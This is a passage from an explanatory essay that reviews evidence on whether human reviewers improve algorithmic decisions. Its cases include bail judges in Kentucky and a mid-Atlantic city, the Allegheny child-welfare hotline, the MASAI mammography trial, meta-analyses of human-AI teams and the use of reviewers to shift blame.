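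Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25 per cent of non-violent offenders, so that judges could give them probation or another lighter sentence. The share of eligible offenders given one went from 34 to 33 per cent. The median judge diverted about 40 per cent of those the tool recommended for diversion, the strictest around 20 per cent and the most lenient almost 70 per cent. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) points out that judges in the state also differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and their knowledge of it.

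Comparing rates before and after a reform can miss other changes in the same years, so it cannot give the exact effect of either tool. But the gap between what the tools recommended and what judges did is too large for those changes to explain, and these judges clearly did not just approve the recommendations. Green goes further and concludes that American judges typically deviate from algorithmic advice in harmful ways, since many of the overrides lead to detention.

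That conclusion needs more than a count of overrides, because a judge might detain a "low-risk" defendant for a good reason. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, provides better support. Judges who usually followed recommendations to release let out more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. If the two groups saw similar defendants, the stricter judges detained many more people without measurably improving public safety. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often.

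#### An override can serve another goal

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, the later, published version of the Virginia research, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges did change their sentencing in response to the tool. They also deviated from it systematically, which suggests they had other objectives. Age is the clearest example. Young people reoffend more, which raises their risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less culpable.

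In simulations, strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young offenders. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggests has made an error if the only aim is to prevent crime, but not if the sentence should also reflect blame. The value of *q* depends on the decision's legal purpose. Virginia's tool produced no detectable gain in public safety, and part of the reason may be that judges refused to use age, one of its most informative inputs, as intended.

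#### Judges who have to answer for a release

Judges also have less admirable reasons to depart from a recommendation. Newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. Kentucky's trial judges have to win elections, and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them. Stevenson and Doleac contrast these states with New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appointed the judges and jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. That reform changed much else, so the comparison is only suggestive.

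Kentucky offers a better test of the effect of incentives. Judges there could already see a risk level before June 2011, and the new law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk cases but not for high-risk ones. If judges cared only about the prediction, a recommendation based on the same prediction shouldn't have changed much. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used high-risk cases as a comparison group and found that decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 per cent for the others. (The overall release rate rose much less, probably because many of these defendants would otherwise have paid the bail and gone home.)

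The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some judges had previously ignored. After accounting for this, Albright (2025), a revised version of the paper, still attributed a 30 to 40 per cent increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation itself. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation bears less blame if the defendant reoffends. Other evidence also fits the idea that accuracy is only one of a judge's concerns. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts, who described using scores strategically to manage conflicting pressures.

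### Black and white defendants with the same score

In the 2024 version of Albright's study, which covers about 142,000 cases, Kentucky's recommendation made bail decisions less equal between Black and white defendants, even though it was identical for everyone with the same score. Before the reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were ten percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

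Only a small part of the difference seems to come from individual judges accepting the advice for white defendants and rejecting it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own response to the reform, the racial gap in its effect shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges work in particular counties, and those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for defendants of every race. Judges whose caseloads had ten percentage points more Black defendants raised their rate of lenient decisions by about four points less.

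Training each judge to treat similar Black and white defendants alike would leave most of the gap in place, because it arises between courtrooms. Automation would have narrowed the gap without closing it. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so strictly following the recommendations would have made them 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, compared with 9.3 points under human discretion. The 2025 version of the paper concentrates on incentives and does not present the racial gap among its main findings, so this estimate deserves more caution than the basic effect of the recommendation.

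### Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done

To assess whether a judge's overrides are right, researchers need to know what would have happened otherwise. When a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice, researchers can check court records to see whether that person missed a hearing or was arrested again. But they can't observe whether someone detained against the algorithm's advice would have done either if released.

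Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of them, or 20 per cent, get into trouble before trial. The algorithm would also have released 800, including 100 whom the judge detained. Of the 700 released by the judge whom the algorithm would also have released, 126 got into trouble. The algorithm's failure rate would have been between about 16 per cent, if none of the other 100 had got into trouble, and about 28 per cent, if all of them had, so we can't tell from the court's records whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

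Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, faced this difficulty in a study of 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. Using only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, they could conclude only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

The researchers narrowed down the estimate using the way the city assigned cases. Judges worked in rotating shifts, so whether people arrested at the same time and place got a strict or lenient judge was close to random. In a hypothetical example, judges release defendants below a certain risk score at different rates. Of the defendants released, 14 per cent get into trouble under judges who release 80 per cent, and 16 per cent under judges who release 90 per cent. Extending this trend suggests that about 18 per cent would get into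 trouble if a judge or an algorithm released everyone below the score.

The method depends on that extended line being accurate. Angelova and colleagues drew it in several ways and got similar results, and the most lenient judges released enough people that the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data. Still, the estimate for any single judge is much less certain than the overall pattern.

### Most judges do worse than the algorithm and a few do better

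A cautious judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends will have fewer failures among those released, even without any skill at predicting who will fail. To separate predictive skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 85 per cent who had the lowest risk scores.

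The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct before trial (missing court or a new arrest) was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have had better results if they had chosen their overrides at random.

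It is harder to defend these judges by pointing to other goals, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas Virginia's sentencing judges could reasonably care about blame. The results were also similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Some judges may have ignored the law and pursued other aims, but then their overrides did not serve the purpose for which the law kept judges involved.

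The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm. That is only about six people, so the review *Man and machine* (2026) rightly treats the evidence about what set them apart as suggestive. They had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience to their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used, so a court could not have identified its best judges by counting overrides.

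The difference appears to come from information that the algorithm did not use. Each judge had a report that gave the risk scores along with details such as the current charges, homelessness or a pretrial officer's concern about mental illness. Judges usually decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to some that mattered. In a survey, they also put more weight on race and other demographic factors, while the skilled judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail.

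Less skilled judges also overreacted after dealing with a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, becoming harsher towards unrelated low-risk defendants. A graph in NBER's research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points, while the skilled judges' rate hardly changes.

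Courts therefore have a choice about who may override the algorithm, which the average results don't show. If a court let no judge override, it would prevent many bad decisions but lose the good ones made by a few judges. It would do better to let only the skilled judges override than to let all of them or none. But it would need years of outcomes to identify those judges, and it would find it hard to tell the other nine in ten that a formula will now decide for them. Angelova and colleagues suggest a gentler option, teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering. Nobody has yet shown that the less skilled judges would learn this.

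### A trial that randomised the score

A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems. Imai and colleagues' *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses an experiment with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial risk tool. In such a trial, the judge receives the assessment only in randomly chosen cases, so any systematic difference between decisions made with and without it comes from the tool.

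However, randomisation does not reveal what a detained person would have done if released. Imai and colleagues therefore treat defendants as belonging to groups that cannot be observed directly, such as those who would commit a crime only if released and those who would not commit one either way. A harsh decision is useful for the first group and unnecessary for the second. The researchers use statistical assumptions to estimate how the assessment affects decisions in each group, then test how much the estimates change if those assumptions are wrong.

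The results are tentative. The assessment may have helped the judge avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for women at all levels of risk, and may have encouraged stricter decisions for men it classed as risky. Whether those stricter decisions are desirable depends on how well the tool identified risky men.

The trial also answers a different question from the study in the mid-Atlantic city. It compares judges who have the tool with judges who do not, so it can show whether the algorithm helps a human. It cannot by itself show whether the human improves on the algorithm, because no group of defendants had their cases decided by the algorithm alone. A judge might decide better with the tool than without it and still do worse than the algorithm alone, so a legislator who wants to know whether a mandatory reviewer is worth having needs a comparison with the algorithm alone.

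### Hotline workers who resisted wrong scores

The best reason to let people overrule software is that it sometimes works from bad data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes this argument for courts and adds that a case may have unusual facts that a general rule did not anticipate. The strongest evidence that people can use an override to correct for such problems comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

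Workers there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records of earlier welfare involvement, criminal justice, behavioural health and other matters. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is in the top range, the tool shows a "mandatory" flag. A worker can still screen out a flagged call with a supervisor's approval.

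The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool wrong inputs. For example, database queries were returning zeros for families who did have a history. The fault had accidentally created an experiment that no ethics board would have allowed with real children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that workers had seen.

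The 11,802 calls in the study include some from before the tool was introduced, and comparing the two periods shows that workers took some account of it. They screened in about 45 per cent of calls in both periods, but the calls they chose matched the tool's predictions more closely after its introduction. Among calls that should have carried a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

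When the displayed score was too low, workers often seemed to notice. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they screened in nearly 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Calls whose true score warranted the mandatory flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

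Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They screened out 43 per cent of the calls where the mandatory flag was a mistake, but also 34 per cent of all calls that showed the flag. By the override formula, these rejections would have brought decisions closer to the correct flags only if at least 40 per cent of the flags were mistaken, which is unlikely because most displayed scores were right or nearly right. The other rejections were not necessarily errors, since the county never meant the score to settle the decision. A caller may have explained, for example, that the child now lives safely with a grandmother. Still, the study is better evidence that workers can spot a danger the software has missed than that their overrides improve accuracy overall.

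The results also call for caution because the recalculated score is a better prediction but may still be wrong about a family, and some records had changed by the time of the recalculation. The researchers also had no investigation results for calls that workers screened out. This is the reverse of the problem with detained defendants, because here the outcomes are missing for cases where no one intervened. Even so, the workers' decisions often matched a score they had never seen, which is hard to explain if people always defer to a machine.

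#### Race and the hotline

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later reported that Allegheny's workers had reduced racial disparity compared with what the tool alone would have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool neither significantly reduced nor worsened disparities. These findings are compatible because the first uses full automation as its baseline and the second uses decisions made before the tool was introduced. If the tool's recommendations were more unequal than the workers' earlier decisions, and the workers resisted the most unequal ones, disparity could stay about the same as before but lower than under full automation.

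In Kentucky, discretion made the racial gap larger than the recommendations alone would have. So people don't always correct an algorithm's bias, nor do they always add their own. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that individual decisions got better, because workers could shrink it by investigating more white families who need no help or by overlooking Black children who do. Ruling this out would require data on what happened to the children afterwards.

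### Why the hotline workers could catch the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the workers' success to the information they had. The workers heard the call, and they had the time and access to check the county's records, which showed a family's real history even when the tool had counted it as zero. Most had learned the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the raw records. It is unknown whether workers hired since then would do as well.

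Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, because the bail judges also had facts that the algorithm left out, and most of them used those facts poorly. The kind of error probably matters more. A worker who sees a score of 4 next to a long record of earlier investigations can tell that something is wrong without predicting anything, but a judge who disagrees with a risk score usually has to predict better than the formula.

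People do not always correct even plain mistakes. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentences recommended under the state's guidelines. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl found in 2012 that these mistakes affected the sentences judges passed. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. The judges could in principle have redone the calculations, but being able to check was evidently not enough to ensure that they corrected the errors.

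The hotline workers may also have had better incentives than elected judges. The county could investigate only as many families as its staff could visit, which is probably why the screen-in rate stayed at 45 per cent. Sending an investigator to one family made it harder to send one to another, so workers could not play safe by doing so on every call. An elected judge who detains one more defendant seldom has to release somebody else. The Allegheny data cannot confirm this guess about motives, but it would be fairly easy to test by comparing hotlines with tight and loose limits on investigations.

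The tool may have helped by showing only a score, without reasons or inputs. If it had listed "earlier investigations: 0", a worker might have spotted the fault on the first day and reported it, and the county could have repaired it for everyone. But the worker might instead have trusted the summary and never opened the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both possible but cannot tell from their data which is more likely.

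## Why human and algorithm have to be judged as one system

Human discretion made decisions at Allegheny's hotline less racially unequal than the scores alone would have, but it made decisions in Kentucky's courts more unequal. A legislator could not have predicted these results from the accuracy of the scores or the general competence of the staff. Researchers who study sociotechnical systems, in which people, technology and organisation work as one whole, argue that this is normal because each part changes how the others behave.

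Suppose a benefits agency buys software that scores claims for the risk of error and has its caseworkers check the results. Their task changes from deciding claims to watching for occasional mistakes, so how well they decided claims is a poor guide to how well they will catch those mistakes.

The caseworkers then change how the agency uses the software. If it flags 200 claims a day and most turn out to be fine, the caseworkers may start to open only those scoring above 90, although the vendor tested it with a cut-off of 70. The agency then catches fewer errors than the vendor's test suggested, even though the code is the same.

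The agency influences both the caseworkers and the software. It sets the cut-off and the daily target, and decides whether a caseworker who notices a fault has anyone to report it to. If the target were lower, caseworkers might go back to checking cases that score between 70 and 90, and the same people using the same software would then produce different decisions.

*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) applies this argument to five legal responses to automation, including railway safety rules and Europe's limits on automated decisions. Lawmakers and courts had tried to protect some value by adding a human to the loop or removing one. Jones concludes that this backfired because they ignored how people and machines depend on each other.

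Jones also gives a happier example, an online chess tournament in 2005 that people could enter alone, in teams or with computers. Two American amateurs who were good at working with their computers beat teams of grandmasters and the supercomputer Hydra. Former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their better process. But the advantage may not last as machines improve. Crootof and colleagues write only that such teams beat humans and computers playing alone "for at least some time".

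### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each do best in air traffic control. In his list, machines were better at repetitive, routine work and humans were better at improvising. Engineers later called such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A US Defense Department guide from 1987 still included one, in which machines were better at doing many things at once and humans were better at reacting to unexpected, improbable events.

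Crootof and colleagues call this way of thinking a trap for lawmakers, and it is tempting because the lists are partly true. A law that requires both software and a caseworker may give the agency the weaknesses of each instead of the strengths. The caseworker's prejudices can undo the software's consistency, while the software produces results too fast for the caseworker to consider anyone's circumstances.

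A sensible division of labour can also fail at the moment of handover. Software can follow the curves of a motorway but may not recognise debris on the road, so a designer working from Fitts's list would pass control to the driver when debris appears. American regulators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than one second before a crash. People are better than software at making sense of a strange object, but less than a second is too little time for them to do it.

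#### Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 Max

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators took actions that uncovered the core. Their instruments and training contributed to the error. The instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none measured whether water covered the core. The operators also hadn't trained for this kind of emergency. More careful operators would still have had the wrong information, and better instruments might not have been enough without training in the right response.

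Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing initially blamed the pilots, but investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, an automated flight-control system. Boeing had also misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, so the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately. The company had considered a warning light for when MCAS failed to activate, which would at least have made pilots aware that the system existed, but rejected the idea.

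These accidents illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it. After a disaster, investigators look closely at how people and machines interacted, but they rarely do so after the many flights on which a bad interface does no harm. A thorough test of MCAS by itself might also have revealed the flaw, but it could not have shown whether pilots with those manuals and that cockpit would recover from it.

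### What it means to do better together

To judge a human and an algorithm as one system, an investigator has to decide what to compare them with. Augmentation means that they do better together than the human does alone. Complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, means that they do better together than either does alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define it for decisions with two possible answers. If *H* is the human's own answer, *A* the algorithm's, *F* the final decision and *X* the truth, complementarity requires both of these:

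- Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*)
- Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*)

Augmentation requires only that the final decision be right more often than the human alone.

The caseworker in the earlier example decides 80 of 100 claims correctly, and the software decides 90 correctly. On average, they are both right on 72 claims and disagree on 26. If the agency accepts every answer on which they agree, it can get anywhere from 72 to 98 decisions right, depending on how the caseworker settles the disagreements.

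| Caseworker's 8 correct answers that prevail | Software's 18 correct answers that prevail | Correct final decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 78 | Worse than either alone |
| 4 | 13 | 89 | Augmentation only |
| 6 | 16 | 94 | Complementarity |

The individual accuracies of the caseworker and the software are the same in every row, so nobody could predict the outcome from them. The agency also could not get above 90 with a rule such as "always follow whichever is more accurate". Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result that complementarity is generally impossible if the rule for combining answers considers only overall accuracy, so somebody has to recognise which answer is wrong in the particular case.

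Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical case studies and found what they call a "dominance trap". Clinicians could become less likely to correct an algorithm that was much more accurate than they were, and complementarity declined. Complementarity was still possible with some automation bias if the clinicians and the algorithm tended to be wrong about different patients.

The right standard depends on the alternatives. If a law forbids full automation to protect dignity, an agency can reasonably be pleased with 89 correct decisions, because its caseworkers would get only 80 right on their own. But a legislator who requires human review to make accurate software more accurate is counting on complementarity.

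### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

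| Human and AI together, compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two alone, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where AI was better | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, participants chose among fixed options, as a caseworker does when deciding whether to pay a claim. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

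Two tasks from one of the experiments show why it matters whether the human or the AI is better alone. The AI was 73 per cent accurate on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer.

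The relative accuracy of people and AI helps to predict whether combining them will help or hurt, so the claim that combined performance can't be predicted from how each performs alone is slightly too strong. But the results varied enormously between experiments, so an average is a weak basis for predicting what one agency's caseworkers will do.

The findings are discouraging for human review, which usually involves decisions and often involves software that an agency bought expecting it to outperform its staff. However, more than 95 per cent of the systems studied used the same arrangement, in which a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether this works better. The effect may also have changed over time, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found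 no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

#### The results for generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. The new analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

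The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. Their researchers could therefore detect augmentation but not complementarity. Humans also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies point in the same direction, which is reassuring.

This time, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both measures. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger improvements over people alone, whereas the earlier analysis found no significant effect. Neither comparison proves causation, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

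A medical trial in Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) shows that people using a model can perform far worse than the model alone. Physicians who diagnosed written cases with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored 76 per cent, not clearly different from the 74 per cent scored by physicians without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent.

But complementarity does occur. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they must have done more than copy its answers. Both of these OpenAI models are now old, and people may find fewer errors to correct in newer ones. The dominance trap suggests that they may also look for errors less often.

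### A trial of a whole way of working

The Swedish MASAI trial, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, tested one complete workflow against another. Under standard double reading, two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this or to AI-supported reading, which worked as follows:

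1. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to read the images before they switched on the software's marks around suspicious spots.
4. For roughly the top 1 per cent of scores, their instructions were to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
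5. The radiologists made the final decision, and could send a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the work saved. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results.

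| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

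The AI-supported workflow found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The AI-supported workflow had a lower rate of interval cancers, which could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the workflow was not more than 20 per cent worse. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

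According to Hernström and colleagues, the radiologists used their own judgement on the cases the software flagged, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the women in the highest-scoring group despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling everyone in that group would have meant about 400 more recalls, and probably many more false alarms.

However, the trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to the software or whether the combination was complementary in the strict sense. A hospital is most likely to ask whether to replace its present workflow with this one, and the trial does answer that question.

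The researchers designed the workflow so that the scores would influence radiologists. Radiologists who saw a high score knew that cancer was more common in that group, which should make them less likely to miss a case, while a low score should make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The same kind of influence did harm in the heart-sound trial, where the recommendations had become unreliable.

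Other studies have used similar software in different roles. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI acted as a third reader beside two radiologists who could not see its results. A mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which other ways of using AI found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than double reading without AI. They think MASAI's workflow may explain its larger gain, but MASAI also used different software, so the workflow's share of the difference is unknown.

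### Three places for a human in a computation

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify such arrangements with an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an abstract computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the human as that source. They call a question a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different final outputs, and illustrate three arrangements with a route planner:

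- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real query. The planner offers one route, and the driver can take it or leave it. Mathematically, the software computes a total function, so its output doesn't depend on the human, who can only stop it.
- **Endpoint action** involves exactly one real query, and the human's answer becomes the output. The planner offers the fastest route, the most economical one and so on, and the driver chooses. This corresponds to a many-one reduction.
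- **Involved interaction** involves more than one real query, potentially with no limit set in advance. The driver wants to visit a sibling, the planner asks when and with how much luggage, and it may end up suggesting the train. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for high-stakes decisions because people can contribute what they know and notice problems before the software has finished. For example, a caseworker might enter that three months of wages arrived at once, and the software could then recalculate the claimant's income. The drawback of this interaction is that an investigator may later be unable to tell whether the person or the software caused a mistake.

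The classification is useful for catching a reviewer who cannot affect the result, but less useful for judging one who can, because it is based on what the human's answer *could* change. A caseworker who can choose between "pay" and "refuse" has a real query even if they have clicked "refuse" 5,000 times in a row. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to show how much a human will do than to show that one is present. Their preference for involved interaction is also based on theory, and MASAI worked well even though it is closer to endpoint action.

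#### How a correct fire alarm failed

Chiodo and colleagues cover what the mathematics leaves out by sorting failures into five groups: the AI itself, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Their best example, the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, involves no AI. The alarm system detected the fire in the attic and sent the monitoring office a message, but the message did not give the exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day in the job, and French fire alarms never alert the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts.

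The employee phoned a guard, who had to climb for about six minutes to check the attic. The guard went up the wrong stairs, to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang his manager, who did not answer at first. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first alarm.

The detector would have passed a test on its own, because it detected the fire. A more experienced employee might have helped, but so might a more precise message, a second guard or a rule to call the fire brigade after five minutes. Several of these changes would have cost very little, and someone could have found that they were needed by setting off the alarm one afternoon and timing the response.

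### Where the system ends

If managers, regulators and laws can all affect the result, an investigator has no clear place to stop. The Boeing case, for example, extends from the cockpit to the Federal Aviation Administration. Nobody can run an experiment on a system that includes everything, and an agency could use such a wide definition to spread responsibility across so many parties that nobody has to fix anything.

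Where to draw the system's boundary depends on the choice being made. A hospital choosing between two ways to read mammograms should include whatever differs between them, such as the software, the cut-offs and the number of readers. It can leave out national law, which is the same either way, but a legislator comparing two laws can't. The boundary also has to include the outcome that matters. If MASAI had measured only the radiologists' decisions, it would have missed the cancers they overlooked.

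Systems also change over time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. Under MASAI's rules, two radiologists would therefore read more of these cancers. This could be an improvement, but radiologists might also learn to trust low scores more and read those mammograms less carefully. No hospital can repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every update, so at some point it has to rely on separate evidence about the software and the radiologists.

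### Whether results carry over to other places

If results depend on how people, software and organisation interact, a good result in one place is weaker evidence that the system will work elsewhere. The sociotechnical argument therefore creates a practical problem, because trials of whole systems are also the most expensive kind. Hernström and colleagues warn that the MASAI trial took place in one Swedish region, with one brand of software and a low recall rate. Of its 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in reading screening mammograms.

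The gain in detection seems to carry over to other settings. In a Spanish study that compared women screened with AI support to earlier patients, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, but readers recalled about three times as many women as in MASAI and saved no work. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two other non-randomised studies, in which detection rose by 17 and 18 per cent. A hospital elsewhere could reasonably expect to find more cancers with AI, but it should be less confident about the number of false alarms or the hours saved.

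Testing the algorithm alone doesn't avoid this problem. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis as higher-risk only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### When testing the algorithm alone is enough

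Testing the algorithm alone can be enough when no person takes part in the decision. Sánchez cites a trial in which an autonomous system checked 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease. It detected 87.2 per cent of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not, with no specialist checking its results at the point of care. A clinic would still need to know whether its staff can take usable photographs and whether patients turn up for treatment, but it would not have to study how a reviewer responds to the output.

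Testing the parts separately can be enough to reject a system. Robodebt's averaging rule was unlawful whoever applied it, so it could be rejected without a trial with caseworkers. An algorithm's poor accuracy is a weaker reason for rejection, because an inaccurate algorithm can still help people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people did significantly better with Llama-3.1-8B, a relatively weak model, than alone.

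Testing the algorithm alone is also enough when the reviewer never changes anything. If a doctor signs 50 denials with one click, the decisions are exactly as accurate as the software's, so the insurer can measure its error rate without considering the doctor. An insurer that claims its doctors do influence the decisions would have to compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without them.

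## How a human reviewer shifts blame and reassures the public

Even a reviewer who never changes a decision can be useful to the organisation. An insurer whose doctors sign denials without reading them can still tell patients that a doctor decided. Green counts this as the second flaw of human oversight policies, alongside reviewers' poor record at catching errors. In Green's account, the reviewer makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt and can then take the blame when something goes wrong.

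### Permission that depends on a person

Green asks why policymakers want people to override algorithms. Sometimes policymakers don't trust the algorithm's accuracy. Green argues that an agency should then improve the algorithm or stop using it, because people's overrides often make matters worse. In other cases, the algorithm leaves out something the decision requires, as a pretrial risk score leaves out the defendant's job and family. Green thinks the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it in these cases too.

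That argument is convincing for an inaccurate system but too strict for an incomplete one. A doctor may order a blood test that could not diagnose anyone by itself, and nobody thinks the doctor is there to cover for a bad test. But a reviewer, like the doctor, has to give the other evidence its proper weight, and seeing a risk score can make that harder.

To prove that a human reviewer creates false security, critics need a case where someone approved a system because a person was involved. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is a good candidate.

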